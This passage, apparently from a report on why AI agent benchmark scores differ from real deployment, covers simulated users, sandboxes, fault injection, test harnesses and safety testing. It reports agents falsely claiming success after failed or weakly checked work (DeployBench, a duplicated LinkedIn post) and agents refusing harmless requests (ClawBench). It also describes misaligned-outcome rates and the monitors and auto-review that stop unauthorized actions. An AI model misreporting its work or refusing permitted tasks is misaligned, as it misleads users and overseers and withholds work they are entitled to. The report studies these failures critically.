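However, testing with simulated users can either understate or overstate an agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels measured with a simulated user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people to play the customers. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Chance may explain part of the rise on the hardest tasks, because an agent will probably do a little better when rerun on tasks chosen because it failed them five times out of five, but it doesn't explain the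 fall on the moderate ones.

The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent passed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing with a single simulated customer also hides differences among real customers. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

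Methods for checking simulators can also miss flaws. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users so that they gave one agent more favorable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the four sets of checks studied detected the altered feedback.

Even the human participants had a written goal and were playing someone else, so they had less reason than a real customer to be unsure what they wanted or to change their minds halfway through.

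### Short requests in cluttered workspaces

Most everyday requests are short because the user expects the assistant to look things up. The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains an open-source harness for personal agents, built a benchmark around such requests and released it in November 2026. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) describe grouping more than 10 million requests from users who had agreed to share them, and having a model write a typical scenario for each group. Developers turned the scenarios into 100 tasks. The median request is 43 words long. A language model grades 90 of the tasks, and the median workspace for these holds 188 files, such as emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date or contradictory. An agent passes one of these tasks only if it meets every criterion listed for it.

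*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported that even the leading models failed about four in ten attempts. A December edition raised the number of models from 12 to 19, and the top of the ranking did not change. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The average pass rate across all combinations of model and harness was 42.9%.

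One task is to pick a restaurant for Zainab and three friends that evening. The request leaves out nearly all the details that matter, but they are in the workspace's 180 files. One friend is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame. Zainab has to be back online by 8:45, and the group doesn't want to spend more than usual. A saved web page lists a bistro as open, but according to a newer email, it is closed for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a table, but not at its nearby branch. Another restaurant has already confirmed a booking that takes both allergies into account.

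Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only the criterion on naming sources. Without that criterion, 738 attempts, or 87%, would have passed. The request was for the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing, but it didn't list the five records that the grading rule required: a chat, a calendar, a list of past bills, the booking and a table of vouchers. In one recorded attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of them. Given the wording of the request, naming three could reasonably have seemed enough.

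Koc and colleagues placed criteria about naming sources in 77 of the 100 tasks, so a useful result could still count among the four in ten not fully completed. The grading also adds some error. When people rechecked a sample of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, and one mistaken fail is enough to fail the whole attempt.

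Other failures would matter more to the user. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that the plan must cover a child's school pickup, perhaps often because the answer didn't mention it. Among all attempts that got every point of substance right, 11.2% broke at least one safety criterion, a category that includes revealing private information. In the dinner task, for example, Zainab had asked in the chat that nobody quote a friend's private note. The agent can find constraints like these in its environment, but it has to realize that they apply.

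### What questions and corrections can repair

Products already let agents ask users questions. Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex and Cursor offer interactive modes. Users can also reply to a poor result, which a single-attempt score doesn't measure. A user who wanted all five sources for the dinner decision could get the missing ones with one more message, though anyone who only wanted a decision wouldn't notice they were missing. Trying again can also help. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of ShellBench's tasks at least once in three tries, but only 48.8% all three times.

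In the clarification experiments, asking questions recovered more than half of the lost performance for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on tool use. But every agent in HiL-Bench had a way to ask questions and most made little effective use of it, so the fact that a product's agent can ask questions is weak evidence that it will ask when it should.

Users can correct an error only if they can see it. They can see when a file name is missing from an answer, but they can't tell from a count of quick pit stops whether the agent took "quick" to mean under 20 seconds or under 30, unless the agent says which.

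## Clean test environments and the systems agents meet at work

An agent given a complete request still depends on the systems it works in. Most benchmarks run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the software works, only the agent changes the data, and mistakes do no harm. Workplace systems break, change and have other users, and each of these differences causes failures that don't occur in a sandbox.

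### How builders make a sandbox

A sandbox for coding tasks is usually a container, which packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and separates it from the rest of the computer. Tasks that need a whole operating system run in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Builders pin the dependencies, fixing the exact version of every library so that later updates can't break a task. They load a fixed set of data, and after each run they discard the environment or restore its starting state.

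*WebHarbor* (2026) applies this method to websites. Coding agents built working copies of 153 real sites, and volunteers compared the copies with the originals and tried the tasks. Each copy has its own small database, so an agent can log in, book a room or place an order. A reset undoes any changes in about seven seconds.

Benchmarks use clean test environments to make results reproducible. Two agents' scores are comparable only if both faced the same problem, and an automated checker needs an answer that remains correct. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that changing data on a live site can make the answer key wrong. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

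Some tasks are impractical to repeat outside a sandbox. *MobileGym* (2026), which describes a phone simulator, selected 67 tasks to run on a real phone but had to drop eight. Four would have irreversibly changed an account or used something up, and four needed an invented history, such as past meetings.

### Old code on a bare machine

Benchmark builders do much of the hard work before the agent starts, by finding compatible library versions and confirming that the code runs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) left that work to the agents in *DeployBench*. They chose code released with 51 scientific papers from between 2008 and 2025. For each task, the agent received the paper, the code and a new virtual machine with nothing installed for the task, and had 10 to 60 minutes to get the code running. A hidden checker then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. The researchers'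 own setup scripts passed all 51 tasks.

| Model | All 51 tasks | Code from 2020 or later | Older code (10 tasks) | Failures in which the agent stopped on its own | Of these, reported as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 12 of 25 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 51.2% | 30.0% | 5 of 27 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 29.3% | 20.0% | 15 of 37 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 28 of 45 | 11 |
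| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 42 of 47 | 17 |

Every model did worse on the older code, but there were only ten such tasks, so a single success changes a model's rate by ten points. One of the ten is SILT, a key-value store from 2011 that no longer compiled because newer versions of its libraries had removed features it used. GPT-5.4-Mini made the simple substitutions, got stuck, and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line adapter between the old code and the modern library, changed eight other files, and passed.

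In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own before reaching a time or step limit, and in 60 of those it reported success. In 86 of the 102, the agent had run a meaningful check, but it often tested something easier than the paper's experiment. On one machine-learning artifact, GPT-5.3-Codex tested the installed library on a toy model and declared the job done. The paper's own training script then crashed because a package was missing. In a ready-made sandbox, the package would already have been installed, so the weak check would have done no harm.

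Old code inside a company can be even harder to get running. Each DeployBench artifact comes with a paper describing it, and Wang and colleagues excluded any artifact they couldn't get running themselves. An engineer who inherits an undocumented billing program can't be sure that it will run at all, though they can ask a colleague for help. Newer models in better harnesses would also probably score higher than these five did.

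### Live websites and their copies

Around 2025, developers of web agents were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61%. Both benchmarks use live sites, so a move to the real web doesn't explain the gap. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. An agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic scoring also matched human judgments poorly.

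*WebHarbor* offers a closer comparison, with four agents tested on WebVoyager's live sites and on copies of the same sites.

| Agent's model | Live sites | Copies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The agents ranked in the same order on the copies as on the live sites, which supports using the copies to choose between agents, but the gaps between their scores changed. GPT-5.1 trailed the larger Qwen model by 10.5 points on the live sites and by only 1.7 on the copies. The researchers attribute the higher scores on the copies to fewer outdated tasks and fewer access restrictions. On the live web, they found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date and that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks. So part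 of the difference between live and copied-site scores comes from outdated tasks, which have no counterpart in deployment, and part comes from obstacles that a user's agent would also meet.

Researchers have to decide how to count tasks that a site blocks. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) observes that failures on live sites mix the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions. If bot detection blocks 38% of the tasks and an agent passes 70% of the rest, it scores 70% when the blocked tasks are left out and 43% when they count as failures. The first figure is better for comparing models, but the second is closer to what a user would experience, unless the user steps in to pass the site's check.

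Most live tests only ask agents to find information, so that they don't place real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes purchases, bookings and job applications among its 153 tasks on 144 live sites, and uses a browser extension to block the final request before it reaches the site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, passing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed only 6.5%. Agents got stuck on anti-bot checks, refused harmless requests, or filled in everything but stopped before the last click.

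Zhang and colleagues contrast these scores with much higher ones from sandboxes, but the tasks differ too, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of live sites. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on a version of WebArena, a sandbox, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. Live sites alone therefore can't explain why the model scored only 6.5% on ClawBench. In ClawBench's harness, it made an average of only 13 tool calls per task and often quit early. The type of task, the harness and the model's caution about consequential actions probably explain most of the gap. Newer agents can do well on varied live tasks. Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of 100 tasks in the company's own test.

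### Changing data, expired logins and other people's work

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) includes a sandbox task in which an agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, each with ten seats left, and nobody else is buying seats. An agent that doesn't check the price again before booking gets full marks in the sandbox. On an airline's site, the cheaper fare could disappear between the search and the booking, and the same agent would pay more than it had told the user. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lists similar omissions from its own copies of websites, including content that updates, pages that load in stages, personalized recommendations and links to outside services.

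Many sandboxes also omit logins by signing the agent in before it starts. *WebHarbor* turned off automatic login on WebArena and put the username and password in the task description. The success rates of four small models fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points, even though the passwords worked. An expired password or a missing permission is harder to handle because trying again never helps. An agent that treats the refusal like a brief network fault will retry until it runs out of steps, and one that looks for another way in may break the company's rules. The agent usually has to ask someone to restore its access. ClawBench excludes tasks with mandatory phone codes or identity checks, so it also misses some cases where an agent needs a person's help.

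When colleagues change the same records, an agent can make errors that it would never make working alone. Suppose an agent opens a customer's record and spends ten minutes preparing an update, while a colleague corrects the customer's address. If the agent then saves the whole record, it restores the old address, and the next parcel goes to the wrong house. The agent has followed its instructions and every tool has worked. To avoid the error, the agent would have to read the record again just before saving, or the database would have to reject changes based on an old version.

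Earlier runs also leave things behind. An agent that abandons a purchase may leave an item in the shopping cart, and the next run may buy it along with whatever the user wanted. A failed installation can leave half its files in place, so the second attempt runs into a problem the first didn't have. A reset removes these leftovers. Even ClawBench starts each run with a fresh browser profile, because otherwise an agent's score would depend on which task it had done before.

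### Timeouts and partial failures

Researchers can bring some of this disorder into a sandbox through fault injection, which means causing errors deliberately. In ReliabilityBench, a program sits between the agent and its tools and makes some calls go wrong. Its main faults fall into three groups:

- **Network faults.** The call times out or the connection drops.
- **Rate limits.** The service refuses the call because it has received too many, or suspends the account.
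- **Bad data.** The reply is cut short, empty, out of date or in a changed format.

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which also has the agent review its own failures. There were 1,280 runs in total, including repeats and separate tests of single fault types. At the fault level used, 17.5% of tool calls went wrong.

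Faults lowered ReAct's reliability by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10.0%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, so Reflexion's extra review didn't help. Rewording the tasks also lowered the pass rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. In the tests of single fault types, agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with truncated replies and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each type had only 80 runs, of which agents passed 79, 78 and 75 respectively, and chance could easily produce a difference of four.

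Gupta also suggests that a benchmark score of 90% means 70–80% in production. The experiments don't support that conversion, because they included no production system. The score for timeouts needs even more caution, because ReliabilityBench simulates a timeout by returning an error without running the tool, so trying again is always safe. In a real timeout, the tool may already have run, and trying again may not be safe.

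### A payment that goes through twice

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $40 for an order. It calls the payment service, which charges the card, but the network loses the reply. After 30 seconds the agent sees a timeout and tries again.

| Event | In deployment | In a sandbox that fakes the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| First call | The service charges $40 | The injection program intercepts the call, and no charge occurs |
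| What the agent sees | "Timeout" | "Timeout" |
| Second call | The service charges another $40 | The service charges $40 |
| Result | The customer has paid $80 | The customer has paid $40, and the agent passes |

The agent behaves identically in both columns. The sandbox rewards the retry that costs the deployed customer $40.

A more realistic sandbox would process the first charge but withhold the reply from the agent. Its checker could still miss the double charge if it checked only whether the order was marked as paid, which is also true after two charges, or if it ran while the first charge was still pending. The reset then deletes both charges, and there is no customer to notice the extra one on a card statement and report it. To catch the error, the test has to record every charge, wait for late ones, and count them before it resets.

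*RetryBench* (2026) explains why an agent can't simply learn to always retry or never retry after a timeout. The call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without the agent seeing the result. A retry completes the task in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two. The benchmark records the agent's decision and replays it in each situation that fits what the agent saw, so an agent that retried without good grounds doesn't get credit for being lucky.

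Checking before a retry helps but isn't always enough. In a test described in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a software announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts before publishing again. The first post then arrived late, leaving two announcements, and the agent reported the task as complete.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller sends with a request. If the same key arrives twice, the service returns the first result and doesn't repeat the action. In another run, Opus 5.5 attached such a key to its post, and its retry created no duplicate. This works only if the retry uses the same key. The advice in *Idempotency Issue Causing Duplicate Payment Attempts Through the Square Payments API Integration*, a thread on the developer forum of the payment company Square, is to create the key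 once per checkout, before the first attempt, and store it.

This is harder with agents than with ordinary programs. A program resends the same request, but an agent writes a new one, as *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), on the engineering blog tianpan.co, points out. The agent may reword a note or round a number differently. If software computes the key from the request's text, the change produces a new key and the service charges again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and the time period. That formula has the same weakness unless the harness stores and reuses the first key. The paper also acknowledges that without a key, checking first leaves a short window in which two simultaneous retries can both go through.

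If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can forbid retries. The documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends this for charging a card, so that the step runs at most once. This may leave an order unpaid, which is easier to fix than an unexplained second charge.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Injected faults are usually more regular than real ones. ReliabilityBench decides separately whether each call goes wrong. At a fault rate of 17.5%, four attempts in a row would all fail about once in a thousand times (0.175⁴ ≈ 0.0009), so an agent that keeps retrying almost always gets through. When a real service goes down for an hour, every attempt in that hour fails, and if the outage comes from overload, thousands of agents retrying together can make it worse.

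Some newer tests model how long faults last. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), half of the retries after a timeout succeed, but a denied permission stays denied. The operating system issues that refusal, so the agent sees a genuine error message. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 code repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. This is better than choosing the mix by intuition, but people record only the incidents they notice, so faults that return believable wrong answers are probably too rare in the data.

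*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injects faults in which a tool appears to work but returns a number that is off by 20–60%, or a list with one item missing. There is no error message, so the agent can notice the problem only by comparing the answer with something else it knows. Each fault in this test occurs once per run. A real pricing service with a bad update might return wrong numbers all day, and querying it again would seem to confirm them.

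Test designers also make faults far more common than they would be in a working service. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) raises the chance of a fault to as much as 50% at each step. This is a sensible way to study recovery without waiting for rare events, but the resulting pass rate doesn't predict how often an agent will succeed in deployment. In the earlier formula for field success, fault injection helps estimate the chance of an accepted outcome when a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur.

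### Noise from the test's own machines

Sandboxes also have faults. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Other faults affect the score and look like failures by the agent.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do in a command-line terminal. The engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied the computing resources across six settings. The strictest setting killed any container that exceeded the task's recommended resources, even for a moment, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

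Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores barely changed, since most of the runs this saved would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need much less memory.

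The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they didn't measure this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that random variation could also change SWE-bench Verified scores by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which single run they used. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test setups are documented and matched.

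A company can't remove this uncertainty by finding the "correct" resource limit, because its own systems have limits too. If its agents will work in small containers, a benchmark score from a machine with no resource limit may overstate what they can do there, and the top-scoring agent may run out of memory.

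## Test harnesses and the products users get

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. At low reasoning effort, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

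A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with a harness. Instead of the leaderboard's harness, most users get a product such as Codex or Claude Code, whose developer has tuned the harness to its own models and keeps changing it.

OpenAI had looked into the effect in July 2026, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match those in ChatGPT and Codex, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

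OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, then listed scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. Sol's score came from ARC Prize's official harness, which OpenAI had in July largely blamed for the low result. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so it is still far ahead of Sol, but part of the published gap comes from the change of harness.

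### What changes between a test and a product

Most of the differences between a leaderboard run and a product can either help or hurt.

| What differs | How it can raise success | How it can lower success |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the agent rules and context it needs | A rule about style can cut useful work short |
| Number of tools | The agent can reach more information | The agent has more chances to pick the wrong tool |
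| Context handling | Earlier findings stay available | The agent forgets why it took a step and repeats it |
| Retries | The agent recovers from a brief fault | The agent repeats an action that had already worked |
| Reasoning budget | The model thinks longer about hard tasks | A low default saves time but costs accuracy |
| Time and step limits | A loose limit lets slow work finish | A tight limit cuts off nearly finished work |
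| Permission prompts | The user stops a mistake before it happens | The agent waits for an answer that never comes |
| Added safeguards | They block harmful actions | They block legitimate work too |
| Model routing | A second model handles what the first refuses | The user gets a weaker model than the one in the test |
| Silent updates | They fix faults | They introduce faults after the test |

Several of these affect the scores in the Astra announcement. OpenAI listed each model's best score at any reasoning effort, which a user on the default setting may not get. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, Sol scored 5.5% with a 300-turn limit and 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. On a medical benchmark, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5.1's provider refused, so that score combines answers from two models. For two other tests, the figures listed under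 Fable come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards.

Product changes can also make an agent worse while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- **Reasoning effort.** Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default.
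- **Context handling.** An update should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had made its edits.
- **System prompt.** A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic later found that the prompt change cost 3% on one evaluation.

Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks without seeing a drop. Its evaluations also did not reproduce the users' complaints at first, and the reasoning bug took more than a week to find. Microsoft notes that harnesses sometimes change several times a day.

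### The same model in different harnesses

The claim that products running the same model differed by as many as 17 solved SWE-bench issues comes from Joobandi (2026), *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*. Joobandi works for Augment Code, which makes Auggie. Auggie solved 51.80% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, Cursor 50.21% and Claude Code 49.75%, all running Claude Opus 4.5. Joobandi reports that Auggie solved 15 more tasks than Cursor and 17 more than Claude Code, but the percentages correspond to differences of about 12 and 15.

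Joobandi attributes Auggie's two-point lead to its index of the whole codebase. One task needed a fix to password hashing in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Most agents found the high-level functions by searching for text, but the fix belonged in a low-level one. The explanation is plausible, but the lead is smaller than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs on SWE-bench Verified.

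Harnesses can differ much more in token use than in pass rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tests two models, each in three open-source harnesses, on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found no clear advantage for commercial products over METR's own general-purpose harnesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task an agent can complete half the time. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, each against the same model in one of those harnesses, and neither difference was statistically significant.

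One reason may be that these products are designed to work with a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run with an offer such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git", although nobody was there to answer. METR acknowledges that its setup for running the two products was still rough and extra prompting against giving up early might have helped.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences on CORE-Bench. In each task, the agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must get the code running and report a result. The researchers first repaired the benchmark, in which 15 tasks had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. They then ran three models on the new version's 39 tasks, in harnesses that included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the open-source OpenCode and CORE-Agent.

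| Model | Its developer's harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 94.9% | not tested | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4% | 84.6% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent had five hours per task while the other harnesses had 45 minutes, and the reasoning settings of the Claude models varied. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, so the extra time may explain why Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent. Extra time can't explain why GPT-5.4 did so badly there, but CORE-Agent also allowed fewer retries, which may have hurt its results.

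The harness changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, but in only 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Agents that fell back on a figure after abandoning the paper's code passed only about half the time. Opus 4.5 passed 82.1% of the tasks in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks differed between the two harnesses.

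In one task, agents had to run a paper's classifier and report its accuracy. In the CORE-Agent harness, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment, while Opus 4.6 repaired the links and passed. Opus 4.6 also computed the right answer in Claude Code, but the 45-minute limit ran out before the harness collected it.

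Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether high scores carry over to other fields. They wrote 19 tasks, most of them from engineering and physics, and ran 12 configurations of Codex CLI, which scored between 84.2% and 100%, about as well as on the main benchmark. But the best and worst configurations differed by only three tasks, and because the researchers ran no other harness, the test doesn't show whether CORE-Agent's results would carry over.

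The researchers then studied Codex CLI with people using it. Five members of the team tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes by hand and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. They instructed the agent to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. Sessions by hand lasted about 2.1 times as long as sessions with the agent. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions alone, and people stepped in during the other six. The study measured time but not correctness, and its participants knew what it was testing.

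### Work that the harness does for the model

A harness can do so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes any duplicates or totals, and submits the rest. The original harness retried failed calls, fetched every page, cleaned the records and submitted them. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

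The researchers then left those jobs to the model and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. They ran seven models five times each on a task with duplicate records, where 1 is a perfect score. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical files and scored 1. When the models did the extra work themselves, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. Some of the low scores reflect clerical trouble more than poor decisions, since GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything.

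The models tie in the original harness, so it can't be used to compare them. For a company that plans to use that harness, a cheap model will work as well as an expensive one, as long as the harness was written for the company's tasks. On other tasks, the differences between the models will matter again.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, these differences weren't statistically significant.

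### How OpenAI tested Astra's safety

Products often include protections that tests of the model leave out. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it compared how often five models caused misaligned outcomes while operating a computer. It had chosen the tasks because they tended to provoke misbehavior. All five models ran in a generic harness built on the computer-use tools that OpenAI and Anthropic offer developers. OpenAI left out two protections that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally have: auto-review, an automatic check that can deny an action, and a policy on when the agent must ask for confirmation.

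| Model | Misaligned outcomes, generic harness | With auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

The generic harness makes the models easier to compare, because a good score can't come from OpenAI's auto-review. OpenAI acknowledges that the providers' own safeguards and computer tools still differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

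The results are much weaker evidence about products. Auto-review cut Sol's rate by about 80%, which shrank Astra's lead over Sol from 19.6 percentage points to 2.5. The Claude models had no equivalent test with the protections of Anthropic's products, so the table can't show whether a Claude product is safer than Codex. OpenAI also gave no figure for the benefit of the confirmation policy, which depends on whether users read what they approve.

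Astra's users have another protection that the generic harness lacked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all the deployed model's tool use. According to the launch announcement, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop those that look unauthorized. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then get a chance to review the action. For developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which a rate of misaligned outcomes doesn't measure.

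According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also runs its safety tests on difficult prompts without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behavior is acceptable. These tests are useful because safeguards can fail, as they did when Operator bought eggs without asking for confirmation.

The choice of tasks also affects how much safer Astra looks. On the computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, Sol misbehaved about nine times as often as Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Sol received roughly twice as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Astra. The simulation used more ordinary work, so it is probably a better guide to what Codex users would notice, but neither result measures the rate of harm in deployment.

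### A common harness or the shipped product

ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that every model should face the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In February 2026, SWE-bench's leaderboard similarly used one system prompt for every model. The software developer Simon Willison called this important for a fair comparison, but pointed out that it doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

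OpenAI argues for testing its models with the settings that its products use. It trains the models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning handicaps them in a way that Codex users never experience. OpenAI benefits from this argument because its scores rise under its own settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra confirm the size of the effect.

A common harness also doesn't fully isolate the model, because some models suit it better than others. Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and GPT-5.4 scored 51.3%. When each model ran in its own developer's harness, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, at 94.9% to 92.3%. METR's preliminary results were similar, with Opus 4.5 doing better in one of METR's two harnesses and GPT-5 in the other.

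Running each model in several harnesses shows how much a ranking depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with which of two harnesses produced it. Results from the standard harness are more useful to a researcher comparing models under equal conditions. A company choosing between Codex and Claude Code needs tests of those products with the company's own settings and permissions.

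But product tests go out of date quickly. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0. In the newer version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much output. A company that tested the older version and then installed the update would have had a much worse agent under the same model name.

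## Automated checkers and human acceptance

A checker decides whether an agent's work counts as a success. On SWE-bench, a patch must pass every hidden test, both those that check the fix (fail-to-pass) and those that check functions that already worked (pass-to-pass).

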